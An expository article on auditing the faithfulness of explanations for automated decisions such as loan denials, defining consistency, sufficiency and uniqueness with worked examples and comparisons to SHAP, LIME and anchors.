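# Measuring whether explanations of automated decisions are faithful: consistency, sufficiency and uniqueness

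## What it means for an explanation of a decision to be faithful

An explanation of an automated decision is faithful when it accurately reflects how the system that made the decision behaves. Many of the systems that approve loans, shortlist job applicants or rate defendants for risk are too complicated for anyone to read, and separate software supplies the reasons afterwards. An applicant can therefore receive a reason that is clear, sensible and true of her but played no part in the outcome. Consistency, sufficiency and uniqueness are three of the many measures researchers have devised to check for faithfulness. An outsider can compute them without examining the system's inner workings, using only a collection of cases with the decision and explanation each one received.

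### The classifier and the explanation function

A classifier is a function that takes a case, such as a loan application, and returns one of a fixed set of decisions, such as approve or deny. An explanation function takes the same case and returns a statement about it. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) treats the two together as an explanation system, and writes f(x) for the decision on a case x and e(x) for its explanation. One of its examples is a classifier that sorts landscape photographs by habitat. For one photograph, the decision is "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". The explanation picks out a property of the input that, ideally, would be enough on its own to predict the decision.

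Some classifiers need no separate explainer. Anyone can follow a small decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and the answers along the way explain the result. Larger models can't be followed this way, so their owners use post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after the decision and which can disagree with the classifier. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) note the irony of dealing with one complex system by adding another.

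When people call such a classifier a black box, they usually mean that it is too complex to understand. The term can also mean a system whose owner lets nobody look inside, and this sense matters more for an audit. Even a very simple classifier is a black box by this definition if its owner keeps it private. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) treats both the classifier and the explanation function as black boxes in this sense, so outsiders have only the decisions and the stated reasons to work from.

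Explanations come in several forms. Suppose a bank's classifier denies a loan to an applicant who earns $31,000 a year, made two late payments last year and started her current job eight months ago (the figures here and below are invented). The bank might explain the decision with a rule, such as "income below $35,000 and at least one late payment". An anchor is a rule of this kind, chosen by a search procedure so that most cases satisfying it get the same decision. The bank might instead give her a list of feature weights showing how far each item in her application moved her score, such as −0.30 for late payments, −0.12 for income and −0.01 for time in job. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for producing such lists. LIME fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to the classifier's behaviour on inputs close to the case and uses that model's weights. SHAP uses a formula from game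 theory to divide the difference between her score and a fixed baseline, such as the average score, among the features.

If the application includes free text, the explanation can highlight the words that counted most, such as "overdue" in her account of why she needs the money. It can also point to a similar case, such as an earlier applicant with nearly the same figures whom the bank also turned down. A counterfactual gives the most similar application that the bank would have approved, which here is hers with an income of $36,500. Dasgupta and colleagues describe all of these as a decision plus a statement, although some fit this description less well than others. It is clear whether a rule applies to a second applicant, meaning that what it states is also true of that applicant, but much less clear whether a list of weights does.

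### Faithful, plausible, or merely a defence

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that people often confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce what a person would have written, which doesn't necessarily have anything to do with the classifier it is supposed to explain. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations carry legal consequences.

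A faithful explanation can also look absurd. If an accident in its training data led a classifier to deny loans to people who applied on a Sunday, an explanation citing the day of application would be correct. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of evaluation methods, illustrates the problem with heat maps laid over a photograph of a bird. If the map highlights an odd region, the viewer cannot tell whether the classifier relied on that region or the explanation method went wrong. If it highlights the bird, either the model or the explanation may still be at fault. The model's logic can be valid or flawed, and the explanation can be faithful or unfaithful. A viewer who judges by appearances draws the right conclusion in only one of these four combinations. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense therefore doesn't measure whether it is faithful.

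Nobody can directly observe a model's reasoning, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on such tests, describes validating them as an open problem. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use a more modest definition, under which an explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Anyone checking a model from outside has to use this definition, because they can see its decisions but not the computation behind them. They therefore can't distinguish between two classifiers that reach the same decision in every case through quite different computations.

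A justification is an explanation offered to defend a decision, whether or not it reflects how the decision was made. Zhou and Joachims use the word for cases in which the body that decides also supplies the reasons, and so has a motive to make its decisions look good. Their sample justifications, for a system that predicts reoffending, are comparisons drawn from past records, such as that people with a given charge and number of earlier convictions reoffend significantly less often than arrested people overall. Anyone with the records can confirm such a claim. It can be correct even if the classifier never used the charge or the convictions, because it describes how often people reoffend, not how the classifier decides. Martens and colleagues make the same distinction for credit, separating why the system denied an applicant from why the applicant is not creditworthy.

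A provider may defend a decision by giving the real grounds for it, but other grounds can persuade just as well. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that plausibility is best understood as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. They list justification and persuasion as one use of explanations, along with learning to predict better, checking that someone else has understood, and assigning blame.

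### Why a true statement can be a bad explanation

Martens and colleagues describe a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" although the model does not use it. The applicant with eight months in her job could easily be given this reason. She would check it, find it true and probably accept it.

To find out whether this reason explains the decision, she would have to look at other people's cases, because her own file would not show it. Suppose the bank approved 650 of 1,000 applications, including 130 of the 200 from people who had been in their job for less than a year. The approval rate is 65 per cent both overall and in that group, which is what one would expect if the classifier ignored time in the job. The reason for her denial is also true of 130 people who got the loan, so it is close to worthless as an explanation of the decision.

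A statement can also fail by being too specific. If the bank repeated her whole application, every word would be true, and no other applicant's case could contradict it because it applies to nobody else. But she still wouldn't know which details mattered to the decision.

A single explanation may reveal even less than these examples suggest. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what an explanation tells someone who already knows the decision about how the classifier treats other cases. They compare all the classifiers that would have given this decision with the subset that would also have given this explanation, and call the explanation informative if the subset allows fewer patterns of decisions on a random sample of cases. They prove that neither SHAP values nor anchors are informative when the classifier may be any decision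 tree, however deep, but that both become informative if the recipient knows the tree is shallow. The negative result holds for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more is not enough to overcome it. Checking explanations against the decisions in a random sample of cases estimates how often the explanations hold up, but does not establish what the classifier will do with any particular applicant it has not yet seen.

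### Who gives the reasons and who checks them

Three parties have a stake in the result. The provider makes the decision and explains it. The recipient is the person the decision concerns. The auditor is an outsider, such as a regulator or researcher, who checks the explanation.

The recipient of an explanation wants to know whether there was a mistake, what to change before applying again, and whether she has grounds to object. She normally sees only her own case. Providers want people to accept their decisions. They may have legitimate reasons for giving a short or vague answer, since a detailed one can expose personal data or proprietary information, but they may also have bad ones. US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a denial, partly to discourage discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues observe that an unfaithful explanation defeats that purpose, because the lender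 could give an innocuous reason when the actual basis was a protected characteristic such as race.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) argues that a provider has a good deal of room to do this. It considers a provider that wants an accurate classifier and explanations that neither the recipient nor an examiner can contest. The provider can choose the explanation algorithm, set its parameters, influence the exact shape of the boundary between approval and denial, and, for some methods, pick the reference data. The paper argues that these choices give the provider enough latitude even if it doesn't tune anything against a particular explanation method. An honest provider has to make the same choices, which is partly why a dishonest one is hard to spot.

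The auditor needs to know both whether the explanations fit the decisions and whether the provider is hiding something, and answering one question does not settle the other. A lender that turned people down because of their race and told them so would be giving faithful explanations of an unlawful policy. An honest lender that reduces a complicated classifier to two-item explanations will give some that fit badly, because they leave things out. A poor fit is a reason to look further, but it is far from proof of bad faith.

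### Where the three measures come from

The auditor has many measures to choose from. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that propose a measure of explanation quality or a variant of one, and sorted them into 41 groups, 18 of which aim directly at faithfulness. They also found that few measures come with a threshold for what counts as good. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed a small sample of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 44 per cent said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5 per cent either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

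Consistency, sufficiency and uniqueness can be measured without a known right answer and without running the classifier on altered inputs, unlike the measures in the two largest groups in the review. In the largest group, with 119 publications, researchers compare explanations with a known right answer, such as reasons marked by human annotators or built into synthetic data. In the second, with 75, they change the parts of the input that an explanation picks out and record how the classifier responds. An auditor rarely has the right answer, and may not be able to run the provider's classifier on altered cases.

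An explanation that lists two features may mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues show that established measures based on these two readings can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Consistency and sufficiency treat the explanation as a generalisation, so cases that share the stated reason should share the decision. This is a natural way to read a rule, and it is also how a recipient is likely to read a reason for denial, at least if she expects the bank to treat like cases alike.

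Dasgupta and colleagues introduced consistency and sufficiency in 2022. Consistency is how often two cases with the same explanation also received the same decision. If two photographs are both explained by "contains a zebra", both should be labelled "savannah". Sufficiency is how often the cases that an explanation applies to received the same decision, including cases that were given a different explanation. A photograph with a zebra in it should be labelled "savannah" even if its own explanation is "contains a baobab tree". Uniqueness, which had a smaller part in that work, is the share of cases whose explanation no other case in the sample received. They recorded it in their experiments because consistency can't be checked for an explanation that occurs only once.

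Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found papers using one term for different quantities and different terms for one quantity. The terms consistency, sufficiency and uniqueness have the same problem. Dembinsky and colleagues' review uses "consistency" to mean that a method returns the same explanation when run again on the same case. It lists the work of Dasgupta and colleagues under "sufficiency", but describes it in a way that matches what Dasgupta and colleagues call consistency. Elsewhere, "sufficiency" often means masked-input sufficiency, which is whether the classifier keeps its decision when shown only the part of the input that the explanation names. The review also includes a measure that scores a method higher for giving different cases different explanations, whereas an auditor who wants to compare cases wants low uniqueness.

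In 2023, Zhou and Joachims built an audit from the measures and defined uniqueness as a third metric alongside consistency and sufficiency. They took public records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and simulated four classifiers that rated people as high or low risk, including one that did so by race. They then built a justification system to defend whichever classifier it was paired with, using only innocuous facts such as the charge and earlier convictions, and computed all three scores as an outside auditor would. The scores reflected the fit between reasons and decisions more than the provider's motives.

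## Computing the three measures from a set of decisions

An auditor computes consistency, sufficiency and uniqueness from a list of the facts, decision and stated explanation in each case. Each measure uses a different set of comparisons between cases.

### Definitions

As before, f(x) is the decision on a case x and e(x) is its explanation. Let μ be the population, meaning the mix of cases the scores are supposed to describe, such as everyone who applies to a bank in a year. Dasgupta and colleagues begin with the consistency of a single case, which they call local consistency:

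m_c(x) = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

Here x′ is a second case drawn at random from μ. Local consistency is the fraction of people with the same explanation as x who also got the same decision as x. Suppose a bank gives 40 applicants the explanation "low income" and denies 36 of them. Local consistency is 0.9 for each of the 36 and 0.1 for each of the four it approved.

Global consistency, m_c, is the average of m_c(x) over the population. If the 40 applicants were the entire population, m_c would be (36 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) / 40, or 0.82. "Consistency" on its own normally means this average.

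Sufficiency requires a relation A(x, π), which holds when the explanation π applies to the case x. Local sufficiency is then

m_s(x) = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that A(x′, e(x)) )

and global sufficiency, m_s, is again the average over the population. The comparison group now contains everyone of whom the stated reason is true, including people who received a different reason. Wu, Keoliya and colleagues (2024), in *DISCRET*, who use both measures to test a method for estimating the effects of treatments, distinguish between cases "producing" an explanation and cases "satisfying" it.

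The two groups can differ greatly in size. In one experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues explained a classifier that predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The classifier placed a 38-year-old man who worked in farming and fishing in the lower bracket. The explanation was an anchor with three conditions: an education level of at most 9 on the dataset's scale, no capital gains, and a survey weight of at most 116,736. Only 53 records received this anchor, and the classifier put all of them in the lower bracket, so local consistency was 1. The conditions were true of 1,690 records, and the classifier put 1,655 of those in the lower bracket, so local sufficiency was 0.98.

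Whether an explanation applies to a case must depend only on the facts of the case. Zhou and Joachims count a justification as applying to any case it could describe, "even if its claim differs from the decision made". If a reason for denial applied only to people the bank had denied, every comparison would show agreement, and any system would have a sufficiency of 1.

Dasgupta and colleagues call explanations intelligible when one can tell whether they apply to any given case. For a list of feature weights this is unclear, so an evaluator has to define "applies to" before computing sufficiency. Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, treats an explanation as applying to a second case if the second case's own explanation is close enough to it, with a default distance threshold of 0.6. This allows lists of weights to be scored, but it changes what the score measures. The sufficiency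 of "contains a zebra" should take into account the zebra photograph explained by "contains a baobab tree", but this method could exclude that photograph because the two explanations are too far apart.

Uniqueness is a simple count:

m_u = (number of cases whose explanation no other case received) / (number of cases)

Unlike the other two measures, uniqueness describes the sample rather than the population. An explanation that occurs once among 100 applications may occur ten times among 1,000, so uniqueness tends to fall as the auditor collects more cases.

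### Eight loan applications

The following invented example is small enough to work through by hand. Each applicant's income and debt are either low or high, and the bank gives each applicant one reason for its decision.

| Case | Income | Debt | Postcode | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | high | North | deny | low income |
| 2 | low | high | North | deny | low income |
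| 3 | low | low | South | approve | low debt |
| 4 | high | low | South | approve | low debt |
| 5 | high | low | South | approve | low debt |
| 6 | high | high | North | deny | high debt |
| 7 | high | high | South | approve | high income |
| 8 | low | low | North | deny | low income |

Every case has equal weight, as in Zhou and Joachims' calculations, and is included in the set of cases it is compared with. Dasgupta and colleagues' estimator for samples leaves each case out of that set and would give different figures. The next table shows which cases received each reason and which cases each reason applies to.

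| Reason | Received by | Local consistency | Applies to | Local sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low income | 1, 2, 8 | 3/3 | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 3/4 |
| low debt | 3, 4, 5 | 3/3 | 3, 4, 5, 8 | 3/4 |
| high debt | 6 | 1/1 | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 3/4 |
| high income | 7 | 1/1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3/4 |

People who received the same reason always received the same decision, so consistency is 1. Each reason applies to four people, one of whom received the opposite decision, so sufficiency is 0.75. Only cases 6 and 7 have a reason that nobody else received, so uniqueness is 2/8, or 0.25.

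Two cases will often have the same decision by chance, so these scores need a baseline. The baseline is chance agreement, the probability that two cases drawn at random received the same decision. It equals the sum of the squares of each decision's share of the cases. The bank approved four applicants and denied four, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A sufficiency of 0.75 is halfway between this baseline and a perfect score.

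The consistency score is perfect even though the decisions in cases 3 and 8 conflict. Both applicants have low income and low debt, but the bank approved case 3, citing her low debt, and denied case 8, citing his low income. No rule based on income and debt alone could have produced both decisions. Consistency doesn't detect the conflict because it only compares applicants who were given the same reason. The conflict does lower sufficiency, since case 3 is the exception to "low income" and case 8 is the exception to "low debt". Cases 6 and 7 conflict in the same way. In both pairs, the only recorded difference is the postcode, which none of the stated reasons mentions.

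Cases 6 and 7 also show why uniqueness should be reported with consistency. Each has a local consistency of 1 only because it can only be compared with itself. If the bank had worded each of the eight reasons differently, consistency would still be 1 but would be uninformative.

Published figures for uniqueness may not all follow the formula above. Dasgupta and colleagues describe uniqueness as the fraction of test cases whose explanations were unique. Their estimator scores a case zero for consistency if its explanation occurs only once, so estimated consistency and uniqueness should never add up to more than 1. Yet they report a consistency of 0.69 and a uniqueness of 0.5 for one method of highlighting words in film reviews. They most likely divided the number of distinct explanations by the number of cases, which in the loan example would give 4/8, or 0.5, instead of 0.25. Uniqueness scores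 from different sources are comparable only if they use the same count.

### How the population changes the scores

Suppose two more people like case 3 apply, and the bank approves them as it approved her. The classifier and the explanation function haven't changed, but "low income" now applies to six people, of whom the bank denied three. The local sufficiency of "low income" falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and global sufficiency falls to 0.72.

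For this reason, Dasgupta and colleagues advise checking an explanation method on the population where people will use it before deploying it. They point out that an explainer for an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. They also tested the effect by splitting the census records into two populations, placing each lower-income record in the first with probability 0.75 and each higher-income record with probability 0.25. The consistency of all four explanation methods they tried differed between the populations. Anchors scored highest in the first, at 0.934, and SHAP, with its values cut to one decimal place, scored highest in the second, at 0.885. Scores from the two populations shouldn't be compared directly, because the split changed the mix of decisions and therefore chance agreement. The ranking of methods within each population avoids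 this problem, and it also differed between the two.

The choice of population matters most if an auditor collects only denial letters. Everyone in such a collection received the same decision, so consistency, sufficiency and chance agreement are all 1, whatever the letters contain. The auditor also needs the facts and decisions for people the bank approved, even if it gave them no explanation. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 200 had been in their job for less than a year, and the bank denied 70 of them. If the bank cites less than a year in the job as a reason for denial, the local sufficiency of that reason is 1 among the denied applicants and 0.35 among all applicants.

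### Guessing the decision from the explanation

Someone who sees only the explanation can guess the decision by picking a random case with the same explanation and copying its decision. Dasgupta and colleagues call this guesser the Gibbs decoder. Its guess is right whenever the two decisions match, so its accuracy is the global consistency. If E_G is its error rate, then m_c = 1 − E_G.

A better strategy is always to name the most common decision among cases with that explanation. No guesser who sees only the explanation can do better. If E_O is the error rate of this best guesser, then

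E_O ≤ E_G ≤ 2E_O

so the randomised guesser makes at least as many errors as the best one, but never more than twice as many.

The lower bound holds for each explanation separately. Let p₁ be the share of the most common decision among cases with a given explanation, and p₂, p₃ and so on the shares of the others. The best guesser is wrong with probability 1 − p₁. The randomised guesser names decision j with probability p_j and is then wrong with probability 1 − p_j, so its total error is the sum of p_j(1 − p_j), which equals 1 minus the sum of the squares p_j². Each square is at most p₁p_j, and the shares add up to 1, so the squares add up to at most p₁. The randomised guesser's error is therefore at least 1 − p₁, the best guesser's error.

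For the upper bound, the most common decision contributes p₁(1 − p₁) to the error, which is at most 1 − p₁. Each of the other decisions contributes at most p_j, so together they also contribute at most 1 − p₁. The total is therefore at most 2(1 − p₁). Averaging over all explanations gives the bound for the whole system.

For the 40 "low income" applicants, the best guesser always predicts "deny" and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The randomised guesser is wrong 18 per cent of the time, because it sometimes predicts "approve" for applicants the bank denied and "deny" for applicants the bank approved.

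An auditor can also use the bound in reverse, to estimate the best guesser's error rate from consistency. If consistency is 0.90, the error rate is between 5 and 10 per cent. It is close to 5 per cent if every explanation goes with one decision about 95 per cent of the time. It is 10 per cent if four-fifths of applicants receive explanations that always go with the same decision, and the remaining fifth receive one that goes with each decision equally often. The same consistency score can therefore come from small flaws in every explanation or from a single uninformative one.

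Chance agreement can likewise be read as the accuracy of a randomised guesser who doesn't see the explanation. It depends heavily on how lopsided the decisions are. It is 0.5 for a bank that approves half its applicants, but 0.82 for one that approves 90 per cent. A consistency of 0.85 would therefore be well above chance at the first bank but only slightly above it at the second.

Consistency cannot fall below chance agreement, at least when each case is also compared with itself, because sorting cases by explanation never makes the groups less uniform, on average, than the whole population. Sufficiency can fall below chance agreement because the groups it uses can overlap. Suppose a bank approves five applicants and denies five, and gives each a reason that is true of that person and of all five people with the opposite decision, but of nobody else. Each reason then applies to six people,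 only one of whom got the decision it is meant to explain. Sufficiency is 1/6, or about 0.17, while chance agreement is 0.5.

Neither guesser needs to understand the explanation. If the bank replaced its four reasons with the codes A, B, C and D, consistency would stay the same, but nobody could compute sufficiency without knowing what the codes meant.

### Comparing the scores and reading their direction

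In the loan example consistency is higher than sufficiency, but sufficiency can also be the higher of the two. Suppose a bank has ten self-employed applicants. It gives four of them the reason "self-employed", denying three and approving one. It denies the other six and gives them the reason "high debt", which is true only of those six. Among the first four, local consistency is 0.75 for the three denials and 0.25 for the approval. It is 1 for the other six, so global consistency is 0.85. But "self-employed" applies to all ten applicants, nine of whom were denied, so local sufficiency is 0.9 for the three denials and 0.1 for the approval. It is still 1 for the other six, so global sufficiency is 0.88. Sufficiency is higher here because it compares the first four applicants with the other six as well, all of whom were denied.

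Dasgupta and colleagues also report higher sufficiency than consistency in their experiment on film reviews, with estimates of 0.61 and 0.54 for anchors. These estimates are weaker evidence about which measure is truly higher, because the estimator counts a score as zero when there is no second case. This happens more often for consistency, since an explanation usually applies to more cases than receive it.

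Consistency and sufficiency should be high, and uniqueness should be low, but low uniqueness is not enough by itself. If the bank told all eight applicants "you applied for a loan", uniqueness would be 0, but consistency and sufficiency would both drop to 0.5, which is chance agreement. The documentation for the Quantus software lists "lower" as the preferred direction for its consistency score, although it describes the score as the probability that cases with the same explanation have the same predicted label. A user who relied on that label would rank explanation methods in the wrong order.

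When the provider leaves some decisions unexplained, the auditor should report a fourth figure with these scores, the share justified. This is the number of explained decisions divided by the number of all decisions, and it should be high. Zhou and Joachims report it because one version of their justification system gives no explanation when it has no supporting reason, and they exclude those cases from the other scores. Excluding cases can change those scores considerably. If the bank gave no reasons in cases 3 and 8, and the auditor dropped both from the list, sufficiency would rise from 0.75 to 0.92, while the share justified would be 0.75. If the auditor instead kept the two cases in the comparison groups and averaged only over the six explained decisions, sufficiency would remain 0.75.

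### Other meanings of the same names

**Consistency as an axiom of SHAP.** *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses "consistency" for a rule about how feature weights should respond when the model changes. Suppose a bank revises its model so that late payments contribute at least as much to an applicant's score as before, whatever her other details. The weight on late payments in her explanation should not go down. This rule compares two models on one applicant, whereas the consistency measured in an audit compares two applicants under one model. A method either satisfies the rule or doesn't, while the audit measure is a score between 0 and 1. A provider who says that its SHAP explanations are "consistent" in Lundberg and Lee's sense therefore hasn't reported an audit result.

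Some researchers use "consistency" to mean stability, the property that similar cases receive similar explanations. A package description on PyPI, an index of Python software, uses the word this way for a test that compares the explanations of adjacent examples. Dembinsky and colleagues call the same property continuity. A stability test compares the explanations of similar cases, whereas the consistency measure compares the decisions in cases with identical explanations. In the loan example, cases 1 and 6 differ only in income, and the bank denied both, but it cited low income in one and high debt in the other. If the two incomes were just either side of the line between low and high, the different explanations would count as instability. They don't affect the consistency score, which is still 1.

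In research on fair classification, sufficiency is a fairness criterion. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) defines it as the requirement that, among people with the same decision, the true outcome is equally common in every protected group. For a lender, this could mean that approved applicants of different races repay at the same rate. Checking this requires data on race and repayment but no explanations, so a lender could meet or fail the criterion regardless of how well its stated reasons fit its decisions.

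**Masked-input sufficiency.** *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, measures this kind of sufficiency by how far the classifier's confidence in its decision falls when it is given only the highlighted words. Shanklin and colleagues write the measure as s(x) − s(x^R), where s is the probability the classifier assigns to its original decision and x^R is the input reduced to the highlighted part R. If a classifier gives "deny" a probability of 0.92 from a whole application and 0.88 from only the words "two overdue payments", the score is 0.04. Unlike sufficiency in an audit, this measure is better when lower, and it compares an application with a shortened version of itself instead of comparing different people.

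Uniqueness in an audit doesn't mean that a decision has only one valid explanation. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result applies only to additive feature weights, not to rules, counterfactuals or other forms of explanation, though it is easy to read more broadly. They prove that once someone has fixed how to represent missing features, only one set of weights satisfies their consistency axiom and two further conditions: the weights must add up to the model's output, and features absent from the input must get a weight of zero. Dembinsky and colleagues note that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same decision. In case 1 of the loan example, the bank could have cited high debt instead of low income. Both are true of the applicant, and each applies to four people, three of whom were denied, so the two reasons have the same local sufficiency.

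## What each kind of explanation scores by construction

You can determine some of an explanation's scores from its form alone, before collecting any cases. SHAP, for example, has a consistency of 1 for purely arithmetical reasons, so an auditor learns nothing about a provider that uses SHAP from a perfect consistency score. Dasgupta and colleagues worked out what follows from the definitions for eight kinds of explanation. Their results apply to the true scores for a population, and an estimate from a small sample can be far lower.

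### Paths through a decision tree

A provider can explain a complicated classifier by fitting a decision tree to its decisions. Each case ends up in one of the tree's leaves, and its explanation is the full list of conditions that led there, such as "income below $35,000 and at least one late payment". Everyone who meets those conditions lands in the same leaf and receives the same explanation. Each explanation therefore applies to exactly the people who receive it, so consistency and sufficiency are equal.

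Their common value depends on how mixed the decisions are within each leaf. The Gini index of a leaf, G, is the probability that two cases drawn at random from it received different decisions. If μ(ℓ) is the share of the population in leaf ℓ, then

m_c = m_s = 1 − Σ μ(ℓ) G(ℓ)

Suppose a tree splits 100 applicants by income alone. Of the 40 below $35,000, the bank denied 36 and approved 4, so the Gini index is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. Of the other 60, the bank approved 57 and denied 3, which gives 0.095. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.18 + 0.6 × 0.095 = 0.129, so consistency and sufficiency are both 0.871, compared with chance agreement of 0.52.

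This figure is the accuracy of the randomised guesser, although Dasgupta and colleagues describe it as the tree's accuracy in capturing the classifier. A tree that predicts the most common decision in each leaf would be right for 93 of the 100 applicants.

If the tree itself makes the decisions, every leaf contains only one decision and both scores are 1. The two scores can differ if the provider shortens the path. A shortened path such as "at least one late payment" is also true of people in other leaves, so the auditor has to compute its sufficiency separately.

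### Anchors and highlighted words

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced anchors, rules that each cover one part of a classifier's behaviour. For a model that predicts whether loans will go bad, one anchor was a FICO score (a US credit rating) of 649 or less. An anchor's precision is the probability that a random case satisfying it gets the same decision as the case it explains. This is the definition of local sufficiency, so the global sufficiency of anchors is their average precision.

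The precision the software reports can still differ from the sufficiency an auditor finds, because the software estimates precision on artificial cases. For tabular data, it keeps the values the rule refers to and fills in the rest of the row from another record, so it could pair an income of $31,000 with the mortgage of someone who earns five times as much. For text, it keeps the words in the rule and replaces the others with similar ones. Ribeiro and colleagues set a minimum precision of 0.95 in their examples, but their search meets such a minimum only with high probability. An auditor should therefore recompute precision on real cases.

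Dasgupta and colleagues found no direct relation between the consistency of anchors and their precision. Several anchors may apply to the same person, and consistency depends on which one the provider gives her. In the example of eight loan applications, consistency was 1 although every reason had a precision of 0.75.

One useful exception is that consistency must be 1 if every anchor has a precision above one half on the real population. If an approved applicant and a denied one received the same anchor, more than half of the people it applies to would have to be approved and more than half denied, which is impossible. So if an auditor finds two people with the same anchor and opposite decisions, the anchor's precision is one half or less for at least one of them, whatever precision the software reported.

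Günther and colleagues proved that anchors are uninformative about arbitrarily deep trees, but their proof doesn't cover perfect anchors, those with a precision of exactly 1, which mark out a region where the decision is known. An auditor with a finite sample can't confirm that an anchor is perfect, though one counterexample would rule it out.

Highlighted words, like anchors, apply to every text that contains them. Their sufficiency is again average precision, but a highlighting method does not have to select words for precision. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model that rated "not bad" as positive and "not good" as negative, using anchors that included both words of each phrase. A method that highlighted only "not" would give the same explanation for opposite decisions, which would lower both consistency and sufficiency. A method that highlighted the entire text would score 1 on both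 by definition.

### Why SHAP has a consistency of 1

If s(x) is a case's score, φ₀ the baseline and φ₁ to φ_M its SHAP weights, then

s(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. The applicant with two late payments had weights of −0.30, −0.12 and −0.01. If the baseline is 0.60, her score is 0.17, and a bank that requires a score of at least 0.50 denies her. Anyone else with the same weights also scores 0.17 and is denied. Applicants with the same weights get the same decision from any classifier that compares a score with a fixed cut-off.

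*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls a method complete if its weights add up to the difference between the model's score for a case and its average score over a baseline set of cases. Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the case, is also complete, so it has the same guarantee.

The guarantee can fail if the baseline varies. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) writes the baseline, the output with every feature treated as missing, as f_x(∅), where the subscript x allows the baseline to depend on the case. A bank that compared each applicant with others of the same age would have several baselines, so applicants with equal weights could have different scores. The guarantee also requires the weights to explain the same output for everyone. If the bank explained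 the probability of denial to people it denied and the probability of approval to people it approved, a denial and an approval could have the same weights.

Leaving out weights removes the guarantee too. Suppose the bank shows only the two largest, −0.30 and −0.12. Another applicant might have the same two and three more of +0.11 each, for a score of 0.51. The bank would then approve him but give him the same explanation it gave her for a denial. Rounding can have the same effect near the cut-off. Unrounded weights almost never repeat, though, so estimates of SHAP's consistency are often close to 0 despite the proof.

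Perfect consistency means only that the explanation determines the decision. An explanation that repeats the decision also achieves this, and Günther and colleagues use it as an example of a perfectly faithful but obviously useless explanation. SHAP weights contain more than the decision, but the consistency score doesn't show whether the additional information is useful.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that a SHAP weight can be little help in predicting how a small change in a feature would affect the score. Suppose a bank scores applicants on income alone, giving each one 0.2 plus 0.01 for every $1,000 of income. If the average income is $45,000, the average score is 0.65. An applicant who earns $31,000 scores 0.51, so her SHAP weight for income is −0.14. A different model could give the same average score and the same score at $31,000, but slightly lower scores as income rises from there.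 Her weight would still be −0.14, although a small raise would increase her score under the first model and lower it under the second.

Their theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers methods that are complete and linear, meaning that when a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's weight depends only on that feature's contribution. For moderately rich classes of models, someone who has only these weights can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the model responds to a change in a feature. The theorem doesn't cover simple cases such as linear models, where the weights do reveal the response. For complex models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered cases, which an auditor with only a list of decisions can't do.

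### The missing offset in gradients and LIME

A gradient explanation gives the slope of the score with respect to each feature at the applicant's position. At the second bank, the slope is 0.01 per $1,000 of income for everyone, so every applicant receives the same explanation. If the bank approves 65 per cent of them, consistency is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, the agreement expected by chance. The explanation describes the slope correctly but does not show which side of the cut-off an applicant is on.

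Dasgupta and colleagues say that the provider must supply an offset along with the gradient. Its effect on consistency depends on which offset the provider chooses. The constant 0.2 in the bank's formula is also the same for everyone, so adding it would leave consistency at 0.545, even though an applicant could then work out her own score from her income. Adding each applicant's score, such as 0.51, would raise consistency to 1.

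LIME also fits a constant, or intercept, along with its weights. It typically represents each altered version of a case by which of the original features that version keeps. The original case keeps them all, so LIME approximates its score as the intercept plus all the weights. With weights of −0.30, −0.12 and −0.01, the approximate score is 0.17 if the intercept is 0.60 and 0.57 if it is 1.00. LIME fits a new model for each case, so both intercepts could occur at the same bank. If the bank reports only the weights, a denied applicant and an approved one could receive the same list.

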